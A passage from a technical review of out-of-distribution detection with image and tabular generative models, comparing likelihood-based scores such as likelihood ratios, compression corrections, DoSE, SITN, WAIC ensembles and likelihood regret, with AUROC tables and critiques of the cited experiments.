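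The single-image result is even harder to attribute to an exact density. A distribution that consists of one picture gives zero density to every other picture, so the order in which Glow and iGPT rank the test photographs must come from how these models generalize. A single picture has 1,024 pixels, which gives a network that reuses the same weights at every position about a thousand examples of how a pixel relates to those around it. Even in a complex photograph, neighbouring pixels tend to be similar, and a model that learns this will predict smoother pictures more accurately.

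When trained on the same image alone, PixelCNN++ instead ranked test photographs more by their superficial resemblance to that image, which Lu and colleagues attributed to overfitting its colours and textures. This is closer to what a novelty detector should do, and it means that not every architecture ranks images by simplicity when training data are scarce enough.

Before training, iGPT's and PixelCNN++'s rankings were unrelated to their later ones, so the architecture alone explains none of the later rankings. For Glow, the correlation between the two rankings was 0.48. Lu and colleagues interpret this as an architectural bias towards simple images, which training then strengthens. Part of this bias may come from the latent Gaussian. If an untrained flow does little more than rescale its input, images close to mid-grey map near the Gaussian's centre and get the highest densities. Images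 with so little contrast are often simple.

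## Other scores computed from the same models

One can compute a different score from a model without changing it. Several such scores rank photographs above house numbers with an AUROC above 0.9, while the same models' likelihoods give about 0.1. Reversing the likelihood test would do about as well on this pair of datasets, so a new score is useful only if it also works on other pairs.

### A ratio to a background model

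In *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Ren, Liu and colleagues (2019) divide an image into a background and a semantic part, which holds the patterns specific to the training data. They trained a PixelCNN++ on images of clothing and found that the log-likelihood it assigned to an image had a correlation of 0.85 with the image's proportion of black pixels. When they mapped each pixel's contribution for handwritten digits, most of the likelihood came from the black background.

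To cancel the background, they train a second model of the same design on damaged copies of the training images. The damage replaces each pixel value, with a probability *μ* of usually 10 to 20%, by a random other value. This should destroy the shapes but leave the general statistics of the background. If both models capture the background equally well, and the two parts of the image are independent, the background cancels in the ratio:

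$$\mathrm{LLR}(x)=\log\frac{p_\theta(x)}{p_{\theta_0}(x)}\approx\log\frac{p_\theta(x_S)}{p_{\theta_0}(x_S)}$$

A low ratio marks an input as OOD. For PixelCNN++ trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on SVHN, the AUROC rose from 0.095 to 0.931. With FashionMNIST as the training set and MNIST as the test set, it rose from 0.089 to 0.994. The digits' log-ratios clustered around zero, so the models trained on clean and damaged clothing images gave digits about the same likelihood. Neither model trained on OOD images, but Ren and colleagues used some to choose *μ* and other settings. They used greyscale photographs in the first case and NotMNIST letters in the second.

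They also trained a classifier to tell clean images from damaged ones. This estimates the same ratio, because the classifier's ideal log-odds equal the log-ratio of the two exact densities, up to a constant. Its AUROC on the digits was only 0.455. The classifier used a different network with its own settings, but the exact ratio has only one AUROC, so at least one of the two estimates must be badly wrong about digits. We therefore can't infer from the generative version's success how well the exact ratio would do.

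### Subtracting the compressed size

Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues (2019), in *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models*, correct the likelihood without training a second model. They first showed how strongly the likelihood depends on input complexity. They averaged images of random pixels over larger and larger blocks, and Glow's likelihood rose steadily until each image was a single colour. For models trained on CIFAR-10, the correlation between log-likelihood and compressed file size across a dozen datasets was between −0.90 and −0.96. Ranking images by file size alone gave an AUROC of 0.077 against SVHN, about as bad as the 0.083 from Glow's likelihood.

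Their score takes the difference between these two failing scores:

$$S(x)=-\frac1D\log_2 p_\theta(x)-L(x)$$

Here *L*(*x*) is the size of the losslessly compressed file in bits per input value, and a high *S* marks an input as OOD. A compressor that stores an image in *n* bits implicitly assigns it a probability of 2⁻ⁿ, so *S* is also a log-likelihood ratio, with the compressor as a general model of images.

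A model trained on CIFAR-10 might give an image of a house number 2.4 bits per value and a photograph 3.5, close to the 2018 averages. If, for illustration, a compressor stored the house number in 1,152 bytes and the photograph in 1,690, it would use 3.0 and 4.4 bits for each of an image's 3,072 values.

| Image | Model (bits per value) | Compressor (bits per value) | *S* |
|---|---|---|---|
| House number | 2.4 | 3.0 | −0.6 |
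| Photograph | 3.5 | 4.4 | −0.9 |

The model gives the house number a higher likelihood, by 1.1 bits per value, but *S* ranks it as the more suspicious image because the model improves on the compressor by less for that image. Serrà and colleagues suggest, as one option, flagging any input with *S* above zero. That rule would accept both images, so the threshold would have to be set using the scores of familiar images.

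With a compressor called FLIF, the AUROC on CIFAR-10 against SVHN was 0.950 for Glow and 0.929 for PixelCNN++. The results depend heavily on the compressor. For Glow, PNG gave 0.787 and JPEG2000 gave 0.974. But on FashionMNIST against MNIST, JPEG2000 gave 0.493, no better than guessing, while FLIF gave 0.997. A user can't determine from the training data which compressor to prefer.

The figures are also slightly inflated, because Serrà and colleagues used training images as the in-distribution data. With Glow, even CIFAR-10's own test images had an AUROC of 0.618 against the training images, when it should have been 0.5. Some of the 0.736 they report for CIFAR-100 must therefore come from Glow's better fit to the images it was trained on.

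### How common a likelihood is

Morningstar and colleagues replace the likelihood with what they call the "probability of the model probability". Their density of states estimator (DoSE) measures how often familiar images have a given likelihood, whether that likelihood is high or low. The name comes from statistical physics. The typicality test looks only at the distance from the average log-likelihood, whereas DoSE estimates the whole distribution of values and can include several statistics *T*<sub>j</sub> of the same model:

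$$\mathrm{DoSE}(x)=\sum_j\log\hat q_j\big(T_j(x)\big)$$

Each *q̂*<sub>j</sub> is a smoothed histogram of one statistic over the training images, so it is one-dimensional and easy to estimate. For a flow, the statistics are the log-likelihood, its latent term and its volume term. The log-likelihood is the sum of the other two, so DoSE really uses two numbers, but an image can have an ordinary log-likelihood and an unusual split between the two terms.

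*The Signal in the Noise* tested DoSE on a flow trained on CIFAR-10. Against SVHN, DoSE had an AUROC of 0.802, compared with 0.790 for the single-image typicality test and 0.105 for the likelihood. Reversing the likelihood test would give 0.895, better than either DoSE or the typicality test. These two scores do worse because CIFAR-10 is so varied that its test set included both the highest and the lowest likelihoods in the comparison. Both ranked the photographs with the highest likelihoods, which had plain backgrounds, among the most suspicious images.

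### Testing whether a latent code is noise

*The Signal in the Noise* proposes SITN, which uses a continuous normalizing flow but does not compute a likelihood. In this flow, a network learns the velocities that carry Gaussian noise to images. Running the flow backwards turns an image into a latent code. If the flow is exact, the code of a random familiar image consists of 3,072 independent draws from a standard Gaussian, which is enough for ordinary statistical tests on a single image.

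The Gaussian density of a code depends only on the sum of its squared values. Sorting the values of a noise sample from smallest to largest would not change this density, although the result would look nothing like noise. SITN uses two statistics that capture more than this sum.

The Anderson–Darling statistic compares the sorted values *z*<sub>(1)</sub> ≤ … ≤ *z*<sub>(D)</sub> with Φ, the cumulative distribution of a standard Gaussian:

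$$S_{\mathrm{AD}}=-D-\sum_{i=1}^{D}\frac{2i-1}{D}\Big[\ln\Phi\big(z_{(i)}\big)+\ln\big(1-\Phi(z_{(D+1-i)})\big)\Big]$$

The first statistic is large if the distribution of the values has the wrong mean, variance or shape. The second measures dependence between the values. It splits the code into waves with a Fourier transform and divides the standard deviation of the waves' power by the mean power. For independent Gaussian noise, this ratio is close to 1. A pattern in the code concentrates power in a few waves and raises the ratio, so the sorted code would fail this test even though it would pass the first.

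SITN converts each statistic to its percentile among held-out familiar images and uses the larger of the two as its score. The threshold then guarantees a chosen false-alarm rate but not a detection rate. The table gives AUROCs for several scores computed from the same flows, with PNG as the compressor.

| Training data | OOD data | Likelihood | Compression correction | Typicality | DoSE | SITN |
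|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.105 | 0.782 | 0.790 | 0.802 | 0.946 |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 0.496 | 0.615 | 0.421 | 0.432 | 0.671 |
| CelebA | SVHN | 0.179 | 0.077 | 0.656 | 0.776 | 0.986 |
| CelebA | CIFAR-10 | 0.728 | 0.224 | 0.688 | 0.717 | 0.910 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.980 | 0.729 | 0.954 | 0.984 | 0.986 |

SITN has the highest figure in every row, although it separates portraits from CIFAR-10 photographs only modestly. It also did best on average across 19 artificial distortions of CIFAR-10 photographs, with a mean AUROC of 0.85 against 0.59 for the likelihood. Blurring a photograph usually raised its likelihood, so the likelihood had an AUROC of only 0.20 on blurred images, against 0.75 for SITN. The likelihood did better on images with added Gaussian noise, with an AUROC of 1.00 against 0.91 for SITN.

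The paper presents the method as a consequence of the flow's exactness. An exact flow preserves probability, so a set of images with a total probability of one in a million under the training distribution must map to a set of codes with the same probability. But each of those codes could still look like ordinary noise, because any sufficiently small region of noise space is improbable. Le Lan and Dinh's rotation rearranges the codes without changing their overall distribution. So SITN works because of the particular map that the network has learned.

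Viewed as images, some of the suspicious codes have checkerboard patterns, and others keep large flat patches from the backgrounds of the original images. These patches also appear in the codes of CIFAR-10 photographs, which the flow should have turned into pure noise. The researchers consider the patches a failure and suspect the network's architecture. Some of SITN's sensitivity may therefore come from the network's difficulty with smooth areas. Within CIFAR-10, though, SITN's score does not depend strongly on PNG file size, whereas the likelihood, typicality and DoSE scores all do.

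### Noise in proportion to unfamiliarity

Kim and Yoon had shown that adding noise to house numbers removes their likelihood advantage, but a detector does not know in advance which images are house numbers. Their method, Semantic Proportional Entropy Manipulation (SPEM), uses a pretrained encoder to decide how much noise each image gets:

1. A ResNet-152, an image classifier already trained on ImageNet, computes a list of features for every training image, and the method stores them.
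2. For a test image, the method computes the same features and finds their highest cosine similarity *λ* to any stored list. A value of 1 means that the two lists point in the same direction.
3. It adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation (1 − *λ*)*α* to the test image, where *α* is a constant.
4. The flow computes the log-likelihood of the noisy image, and a low value marks the image as OOD.

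The table gives AUROCs for ResFlow, a flow that uses residual networks instead of coupling layers. For the "noise alone" column, Kim and Yoon discarded the test image after the second step and gave the flow only the noise.

| Training data | OOD data | Likelihood | SPEM | Noise alone | Similarity *λ* alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.026 | 0.992 | 0.994 | 0.995 |
| CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 0.028 | 0.936 | 0.946 | 0.953 |
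| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 0.635 | 0.983 | 0.988 | 0.989 |
| FashionMNIST | MNIST | 0.880 | 0.921 | 0.944 | 0.945 |

A flow that never receives the image separates photographs from house numbers almost perfectly. All of the information comes from the encoder. The image can influence the noise only through *λ*, so no score computed from that noise can outperform the best possible test on *λ*.

Here the flow in effect measures the strength of the noise. With *α* = 0.1, as in this experiment, an image with a similarity of 0.9 produces noise with a standard deviation of 0.01, and one with a similarity of 0.6 produces noise with a standard deviation of 0.04. The stronger noise has 2 bits more entropy per value, or 6,144 bits more per image. From an image's 3,072 noise values, one could estimate the standard deviation to within about 1.3%, and so recover *λ* almost exactly. This is why the last two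 columns of the table are so similar.

Kim and Yoon do not claim that SPEM beats similarity alone. To test whether the flow can contribute anything, they replaced *λ* with random numbers that separated familiar from unfamiliar images with an AUROC of only about 0.76. SPEM then reached 0.82 with a flow trained on SVHN and tested on CIFAR-10, so the flow did contribute. But the plain likelihood of a ResFlow has an AUROC of 0.997 on that pair, so adding noise according to a poor similarity score removed most of the flow's own ability to tell the two datasets apart.

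They conclude that a flow's likelihoods depend mainly on entropy, not content. This must be true for pure noise, because noise images differ systematically only in strength. Any reasonable density of photographs would give strong noise a lower value than weak noise, and the flow never scores a clean house number in the noise-only experiment.

### Estimation error or entropy

Zhang and colleagues and Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem offer different explanations for why such corrections work.

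Zhang and colleagues argue that the corrections compensate for estimation error, as the typicality test does when it rejects unusually high likelihoods. A method like DoSE, which estimates how common each likelihood is, should do better still. When the score is a ratio of two generative models' densities, both models share the same error on images of house numbers, and the division cancels it.

Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem argue that ratios work because they cancel entropy. If *R* is the reference model and *r* its density, applying the entropy identity to both models gives

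$$\mathbb{E}_Q\big[\log p_\theta(x)-\log r(x)\big]=\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,R)-\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P_\theta)$$

The entropy of the incoming data, *H*(*Q*), no longer appears, so the result depends only on how far *Q* is from each of the two models. A further proposed condition is that the reference model should be about as close to the unfamiliar data as to the familiar data, or closer.

That condition is easy to overlook, and the Gaussian example, with standard deviations of 1 for *P* and 0.9 for *Q*, shows how much depends on it. Let the reference *R* be a broad Gaussian with the same centre and a standard deviation of 2. The log-ratio is then

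$$\log\frac{p(x)}{r(x)}=-\tfrac38\|x\|^2+\text{constant}$$

This score still falls as the distance from the centre grows, so it ranks every pair of inputs exactly as the likelihood did. The AUROC in 3,072 dimensions is therefore still a few in a billion. *Q*'s average advantage shrinks from 292 nats to 219 but does not disappear, even though *H*(*Q*) has cancelled. The condition fails here because *R* is 977 nats from *P* and 1,228 nats from *Q*. With a reference narrower than *P*, the ranking would reverse and the score would detect *Q* almost perfectly. A background model trained on noisy copies of *P*'s samples would be broader than *P*, so it would fail in this example.

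Ratios also fail on real images. *The Signal in the Noise* found that, for a flow trained on CelebA, the compression correction detected both SVHN and CIFAR-10 less well than the plain likelihood did. Kim and Yoon tested a compression score and a likelihood ratio on ResFlow. With MNIST as the familiar data and FashionMNIST as the unfamiliar data, the plain likelihood had an AUROC of 0.979, the compression score 0.341 and the ratio 0.087. On CelebA against SVHN, however, their compression score reached 0.800, while *The Signal in the Noise* found 0.077. The two groups used different flows, and the large disagreement suggests that results for this correction do not transfer well between models.

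The shared-error explanation fits ratios between two networks of the same design. Schirrmeister and colleagues found that Glow models trained on different collections rank images almost identically, so a ratio between two of them removes most of what determines either ranking. Shared error would also explain how Ren and colleagues' ratio could succeed where their classifier failed, since the classifier is not affected by the errors of two density models. But Zhang and colleagues apply the argument only to references that are deep generative models. FLIF is instead a general-purpose compressor, with no training error to share with Glow. Its success fits the other explanation better, since it also uses fewer bits on smooth images.

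The two explanations are compatible. The identity holds even for wrong models, so entropy cancels whether or not the learned density is correct. A ratio can succeed in either case, so its success on photographs and house numbers does not show whether the exact density of photographs has the inversion. Separating the two explanations would require comparing the same correction on a known density and on learned versions of it.

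### The sign of a compression correction

Lu and colleagues claim that these corrections can improve detection while leaving the preference for simple images largely intact. Their evidence is a score labelled "Glow+JPEG complexity", based on the correction by Serrà and colleagues. On the CIFAR-10 test photographs, its ranking had a Spearman correlation of 0.98 with PixelCNN++'s, 0.86 with the diffusion model's and 0.96 with the ranking by JPEG complexity. The last figure should have been much lower if the correction had removed the preference for simple images.

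The sign of the correction is doubtful. Lu and colleagues define JPEG complexity as minus the compressed length, so that larger values mean simpler images. Write *C* = −*L* for this quantity. The score of Serrà and colleagues is high for OOD inputs, so the matching density-like score is its negative:

$$-S=\frac1D\log_2 p_\theta+L=\frac1D\log_2 p_\theta-C$$

The correction therefore has to subtract *C*. The label "Glow+JPEG complexity" suggests that this score adds *C* instead, in which case both terms would favor simple images. The paper gives no formula for the combination, so it is unclear whether it does.

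The numbers suggest a sign error. Subtracting a multiple of *C* from a score can only lower the score's ordinary correlation with *C*, and rank correlations usually behave similarly. If the correlation was still 0.96 after a proper correction, Glow's uncorrected ranking must have agreed with JPEG simplicity even more closely. The highest agreement that Lu and colleagues discuss for an uncorrected model is 0.90, for PixelCNN++. It is also possible that the sign was right but the JPEG sizes varied too little to offset the likelihood. Either way, the result is poor evidence against the correction that Serrà and colleagues published, which ranked most house numbers below photographs even though house numbers are simpler.

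Lu and colleagues are right about the model itself, because none of these scores changes the density it has learned. The plain likelihood still ranks inputs by simplicity.

### Information that the likelihood leaves out

*The Signal in the Noise* computed both 0.105 and 0.946 from the same trained flow, so the difference comes from how each score reduces the flow's output to a single number. The map from image to code is invertible, so the code necessarily keeps whatever distinguishes the two collections. The more important finding is that two general-purpose tests for noise, chosen without access to OOD images, could tell the collections apart.

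A density model may therefore still be useful for detection even when its likelihood fails. Information about content can be lost in the total likelihood, as the contribution of Glow's last scale was.

These successes do not decide between the three readings of the inversion. The Gaussian example, where a two-sided test succeeds on an exact density, fits the exact-density reading. A learned density that is wrong about house numbers could also produce detectable signs in the latent code, as the flat patches suggest. A different design might bring the same information into the likelihood itself. The successes do narrow the possible limit in principle, because the rule that low density means unfamiliar fails on this pair, but a model that breaks this rule can still be useful.

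Zhang and colleagues' proposition that every score has alternatives it cannot detect also applies to all of these scores. Researchers have been testing new scores on CIFAR-10 against SVHN since 2018, so a good result on that pair is no longer strong evidence of a general detector. Portraits against CIFAR-10 photographs are a harder test. The best score computed from the flow alone reached 0.671 on that test, and SPEM's much higher figure came from an encoder trained on other images.

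## Measuring the model's uncertainty

Most of the scores so far use one trained network without accounting for uncertainty in its parameters. Many other sets of parameters would fit the photographs about as well, and they might give a house number a very different likelihood. If ten training runs all give an image a log-likelihood near −90 nats, the value at least does not depend on the particular run, whereas values scattered between −80 and −100 would mean that the training data do not determine it.

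Bayesian statistics represents uncertainty about a model's parameters with a posterior, a distribution that gives more weight to parameters that explain the training data better. The spread of the posterior is called epistemic uncertainty. Nobody can compute the exact posterior of a large network, so researchers usually approximate it with an ensemble, made by training the same network several times from different random starting points.

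### Averaging several models

In 2018 Nalisnick and colleagues trained five Glow models on CIFAR-10 from different starting points and averaged their likelihoods. The averages were nearly identical to the likelihoods from a single model, and SVHN images still scored higher than CIFAR-10 images.

An average of likelihoods was never likely to help, because the largest one dominates it. For *M* models,

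$$\log\frac1M\sum_{m=1}^{M}p_m(x)\;\ge\;\max_m\log p_m(x)-\log M$$

With five models, log *M* is 1.6 nats. Even if four of them gave a house number zero density, the ensemble's log-likelihood would be only 1.6 nats below the fifth model's, while house numbers had an average advantage of 2,290 nats. If the logarithms were averaged instead, one low value could pull the score down, but this does not help if all five models give house numbers about the same advantage. We would expect this kind of agreement from the variance argument, since its formula gives the same sign for any weights.

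An ideal Bayesian average could fail in the same way. It might average the perfect model of CIFAR-10 with the earlier mixture of that model and one part in a million of a house-number model. All 50,000 training photographs together favour the perfect model by only 0.05 nats, so equal prior odds would become about 51 to 49. Averaging would then hide the two models' enormous disagreement about house numbers, because the average would give house numbers nearly half the density that the mixture gives them, a loss of only 0.7 nats.

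### The Watanabe–Akaike criterion

Choi and colleagues penalise disagreement directly. They borrow the Watanabe–Akaike information criterion (WAIC), which subtracts the variance of the log-likelihood across models from its mean:

$$\mathrm{WAIC}(x)=\mathbb{E}_\theta[\log p_\theta(x)]-\mathrm{Var}_\theta[\log p_\theta(x)]$$

A low value marks an input as OOD. The log-likelihoods below are invented to show how the criterion works.

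| Image | Log-likelihoods under five models (nats) | Log of the average likelihood | WAIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph | −99, −100, −100, −100, −101 | −99.8 | −100 − 0.4 = −100.4 |
| House number, models disagree | −80, −85, −90, −95, −100 | −81.6 | −90 − 50 = −140 |
| House number, models agree | −89, −90, −90, −90, −91 | −89.8 | −90 − 0.4 = −90.4 |

In the second row the criterion reverses the inversion, while averaging the likelihoods makes it worse. In the third row nothing helps.

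Choi and colleagues used five independently trained models in each experiment. The table gives their AUROCs.

| Training data | OOD data | Model | One model's likelihood | WAIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | Glow | 0.075 | 1.000 |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | Glow | 0.756 | 0.997 |
| CIFAR-10 | ImageNet | Glow | 0.938 | 0.956 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10, upside down | Glow | 0.506 | 0.504 |
| FashionMNIST | MNIST | VAE | 0.423 | 0.766 |
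| FashionMNIST | NotMNIST | VAE | 0.920 | 0.987 |

The first row is about as dramatic as a result can be, and it puzzled the researchers, who wrote that the method shouldn't work. They had fitted ten Gaussians to samples from a Gaussian, leaving out a different part of the data each time, and found that WAIC was highest at the centre, just as the likelihood is. A simplified version shows why. Suppose that each model knows the covariance and estimates only the mean, with an error of variance *s*² in each coordinate. Then

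$$\mathrm{WAIC}(x)=-\left(\tfrac12+s^2\right)\|x\|^2+\text{constant}$$

The models' log-likelihoods differ most at points far from the centre, so the penalty is largest for inputs that already have a low likelihood. WAIC therefore ranks all inputs in the same order as the likelihood does, and it would not detect the narrower Gaussian in the earlier example.

Choi and colleagues concluded that it was premature to blame the inversion on the typical set alone. They suggested that the house numbers in SVHN are so different from photographs that their likelihoods depend heavily on a network's random initialization and settings. In support, they found that the distance of an image's latent code from the origin varied more between models for SVHN and CelebA than for CIFAR-10.

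But the models need to disagree only slightly to produce a perfect score. The penalty is the variance of the log-likelihood across models, so if they agree closely on photographs, a standard deviation of 48 nats on house numbers, or about 0.02 bits per dimension, is enough to cancel an advantage of 2,290 nats. All five models could show the full inversion, agree on its size to within a few per cent, and still give WAIC an AUROC near 1. The success in the first row therefore does not show that uncertainty about parameters caused the inversion.

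The squared penalty also makes the result depend on units. WAIC computed in bits per dimension would subtract about 0.0005 for the same disagreement, against an advantage of 1.075, and would show no improvement. Five models give a poor estimate of a variance, typically off by about 70% if their log-likelihoods are roughly normally distributed.

### Attempts to reproduce the result

In 2019 Nalisnick and colleagues tried and failed to reproduce WAIC's separation of SVHN from CIFAR-10 with five of their own Glow models. Their SVHN scores overlapped with the CIFAR-10 scores or exceeded them. They knew of two differences between the implementations, the optimizer and the use of early stopping, and neither changed the outcome. They therefore left WAIC out of their comparison of methods.

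*Bayesian Variational Autoencoders for Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Daxberger and Hernández-Lobato, 2019) applied WAIC to five VAEs. On FashionMNIST against MNIST, WAIC had an AUROC of 0.541, slightly below the plain likelihood's 0.557. With SVHN as the training data and CIFAR-10 as the OOD data, WAIC's penalty made detection much worse, lowering the AUROC from 0.574 to 0.293.

These results come from different models and, in the last case, from the reverse of the usual pair of datasets, so they don't contradict the original figures. But they suggest that the amount of disagreement on unfamiliar images depends on details of training that nobody has identified. No theorem shows that WAIC should work here. It corrects for the gap between performance on training data and on new data from the same distribution, and house numbers come from a different distribution.

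### Disagreement without the likelihood

Daxberger and Hernández-Lobato drop the mean likelihood and keep only the disagreement. They use a VAE and sample its decoder's parameters with stochastic gradient Hamiltonian Monte Carlo instead of optimising them. This process resembles training with added noise, which keeps the parameters moving among settings that fit the data well. The researchers store a copy of the parameters after each pass through the training set. One variant has a single encoder, the network that turns images into codes, while the other samples encoders as well.

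For a test image *x*, the score first divides each sampled model's likelihood by the total:

$$w_m=\frac{p(x\mid\theta_m)}{\sum_{k}p(x\mid\theta_k)},\qquad D(x)=\frac{1}{\sum_m w_m^2}$$

*D* runs from 1, when one model has all the weight, to *M*, when all models give the same likelihood. A low value marks an input as OOD. The sampled models would also have these weights if the image *x* were added to the training data, so *D* measures how much the image would change the posterior. It is roughly the number of models that would still have substantial weight.

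For the invented numbers above, *D* is 3.5 for the photograph, 1.01 for the house number on which the models disagree, and 3.5 for the house number on which they agree. Multiplying all the likelihoods by the same factor leaves *D* unchanged, so a shared bias toward simple images cancels out. When the models agree, the score can't separate the two images, whereas WAIC would still rank them in the wrong order.

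| Training data | OOD data | Likelihood | *D*, one encoder | *D*, sampled encoders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FashionMNIST | MNIST | 0.557 | 0.904 | 0.921 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.574 | 0.807 | 0.814 |
| Eight FashionMNIST classes | The other two classes | 0.565 | 0.693 | 0.683 |

The last row averages results over five ways of choosing the two classes. It is the most realistic of the three tests, and the improvement there is modest.

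In the second row, the models were trained on house numbers (SVHN) and tested on photographs (CIFAR-10), the reverse of the classic test. Daxberger and Hernández-Lobato chose this direction because their VAE's likelihoods failed on it, while their results in the classic direction were "decent". Other groups' VAEs did very badly in the classic direction, and Glow did very well in the reverse. So the table does not show how much the sampled models would disagree about house numbers after training on photographs.

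As with WAIC, the size of the disagreement matters. If one of five models assigns an image a log-likelihood 5 nats higher than each of the others, *D* falls to 1.05. On a colour image of this size, 5 nats is about 0.002 bits per dimension. Because *D* is so sensitive to small disagreements, it is a poor measure of how wrong the models are.

Daxberger and Hernández-Lobato argue that perfect density estimators would all assign an OOD input the same low likelihood. The likelihoods would certainly be the same, but the exact-density and estimation readings differ on whether they would be low for house numbers.

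### Refitting the model to one image

*Likelihood Regret* (Xiao, Yan and Amit, 2020) needs only one trained VAE. It measures how much an image's likelihood rises when part of the model is refitted to that image alone. For a familiar image, the trained model should already be close to the best fit, so refitting should raise the likelihood only slightly.

A network refitted freely to one picture can fit almost anything, so they keep the decoder fixed and adjust only the encoder, or only the mean and variance of the code it produces. If ℒ is the VAE's lower bound on the log-likelihood, *φ*\* the trained encoder and *φ̂*(*x*) the refitted one, the regret is

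$$\mathrm{LR}(x)=\mathcal{L}\big(x;\hat\varphi(x)\big)-\mathcal{L}(x;\varphi^*)$$

and a high value marks *x* as OOD. The table gives AUROCs for the version that refits the encoder, and for a check in which the researchers refitted the decoder too.

| Training data | OOD data | Likelihood | Regret, encoder refitted | Regret, encoder and decoder refitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.193 | 0.875 | 0.195 |
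| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 0.465 | 0.714 | 0.488 |
| CIFAR-10 | LSUN | 0.494 | 0.691 | 0.468 |
| CIFAR-10 | Random pixels | 1.000 | 0.994 | 0.002 |
| FashionMNIST | MNIST | 0.201 | 0.988 | 0.124 |

Regret never failed outright in these tests, but the competing scores did on the same VAEs. The compression correction reached 0.912 on SVHN but only 0.032 on random pixels, and the ratio to a background model reached only 0.265 on SVHN. Xiao and colleagues attribute part of the problem to the VAE's narrower range of likelihoods. Random pixels scored 1.86 bits per dimension worse than photographs under the VAE and 5.33 worse under their Glow, so a compressor's much larger difference outweighs the VAE's.

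They also varied the weight of reconstruction in training. Choi and colleagues had fixed their clothing VAE by giving reconstruction ten times its usual relative weight. With the same weight, the likelihood in this newer experiment still had an AUROC of only 0.191 against MNIST, so the fix evidently does not work for every decoder.

Regret measures how poorly the trained encoder fits an input compared with a refitted one, although it is often described as a broader measure of the model's uncertainty. The gap between a VAE's bound and its true log-likelihood is the KL divergence from the encoder's distribution over codes to the exact posterior under the decoder. Refitting the encoder closes part of that gap without changing the true log-likelihood. Regret is the bound after refitting minus the bound before, so log *p*(*x*) cancels. A high regret on house numbers therefore shows that the encoder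 handles them poorly, but it is not evidence that the density there is wrong.

Refitting the decoder does change the density, but detection then fails. Xiao and colleagues attribute this to the full model overfitting any image, familiar or not. That would account for an AUROC near 0.5, but the AUROC was 0.195, which means that photographs usually gained more density from refitting than house numbers did. This gain was about as misleading as the density itself.

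### Agreement and disagreement as evidence

If two models give the same image log-likelihoods 100 nats apart, at least one of them is wrong by 50 nats or more, so disagreement proves that there is some estimation error. But the error would have to be thousands of nats to explain the inversion, and both WAIC and *D* respond to much smaller errors. It is more telling that averaging five Glow models in 2018 barely changed the likelihood gap.

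Ensembles of this kind sample a narrow range of models, because their members share an architecture, a training method and a dataset, and differ mainly in their random initialization. Models disagree much more when researchers change something else. Kirichenko and colleagues narrowed the networks inside a flow, and Schirrmeister and colleagues trained a Glow against outliers from Tiny Images. The resulting models are also plausible, unless one's prior excludes them, and training the same model from five random initializations would not have produced them. This favours the estimation reading, at least to the extent that the training photographs don't determine the density of house numbers.

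Agreement is harder to interpret, because the models would agree if they had all found the true density, but also if they all had the same inductive bias. Lu and colleagues found in 2026 that PixelCNN++, Glow and iGPT, which have little in common internally, still assigned higher likelihoods to simple photographs after training on only the most complex tenth of CIFAR-10. An exact density would have ranked those photographs last. Models from several families can therefore make the same mistake, and an ensemble of them would probably show low uncertainty about the images it had ranked wrongly.

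The agreement on house numbers may still have a different origin, since the exact density of ordinary photographs might also favour simple images. But the agreement now gives much less support to the exact-density reading. An ensemble could be a better test if its members differed in whatever produces the shared preference and researchers kept only those that fit held-out photographs equally well.

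## Tables, learned features and other data

Nearly every inversion described so far occurred in a model of raw pixels. If high-dimensional likelihoods were themselves at fault, inversions should also appear in other kinds of high-dimensional data.

### Forty-seven tables

Kim and colleagues proved theorems about dimension and also measured how often likelihoods fail on ADBench, a public collection of anomaly-detection datasets. It includes 47 tables on subjects such as fraud and thyroid disease. For each table, they trained NICE, an early constant-volume flow, on half of the normal rows and tested it on the other half plus all the anomalies. They used the flow's plain likelihood as the score. They also ran 13 other detectors on the same data, six classical and seven based on neural networks.

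The likelihood had the highest mean AUROC, at 0.858, compared with 0.836 for the best competitor, a neural method called DRL. The best classical method, which compares the density around a row with the density around its neighbours, had 0.817. The likelihood's AUROC fell below 0.5 on only one table, yeast (0.465), and was between 0.5 and 0.6 on four others. Replacing NICE with RealNVP lowered the likelihood's mean AUROC to 0.848.

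The evidence that the flow ranks first is weaker than the evidence that inversions are rare. For each detector, Kim and colleagues chose the settings with the highest mean AUROC on the same 47 tables used for the test, so the test anomalies influenced the choice. They tried 27 combinations of settings for the flow but at most five for any classical method. When they picked the best settings for each table separately, the flow's lead over DRL shrank from 0.021 to about 0.01. However, the flow's mean rose by only 0.012, so its success does not depend much on tuning.

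### A definition based on competitors

A low AUROC may only mean that a dataset is hard. Kim and colleagues therefore define a "counterintuitive" failure by comparison with other detectors. Let *A*₀ be the AUROC of the likelihood and *A*₁, …, *A*<sub>k</sub> those of the competitors. A failure is counterintuitive if

$$\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^{k}\mathbf 1\{A_i>A_0\}>\beta\qquad\text{and}\qquad\min_{i:\,A_i>A_0}(A_i-A_0)>\gamma$$

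More than a share *β* of the competitors must beat the likelihood, and each one that does must beat it by more than *γ*. With *β* between 8/13 and 12/13 and *γ* between 0.3 and 0.6, no table met both conditions. On the yeast table, only seven of the 13 competitors beat the likelihood, the closest by 0.0002, and eight of the 13 had AUROCs below 0.5.

The second condition is fragile because a single poor competitor can hide a failure. In the original and most famous inversion, Glow had an AUROC of 0.064 on CIFAR-10 against SVHN. If twelve competitors reached 0.95 and a thirteenth ranked images by compressed file size, which gave 0.077 in the experiments of Serrà and colleagues, the smallest gap would be 0.013 and the inversion would no longer count as counterintuitive.

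Kim and colleagues also tried the mean and the largest gap in place of the smallest, and again no table qualified. None could have, because the threshold *γ* was 0.3 and no competitor beat the likelihood by more than 0.166 on any table. When they lowered *γ* with the original definition, the first table to qualify was Lymphography, at a *γ* below 0.001. The likelihood's AUROC there is 0.975, and ten competitors do slightly better. The definition evidently measures how a detector ranks among its competitors rather than inversion.

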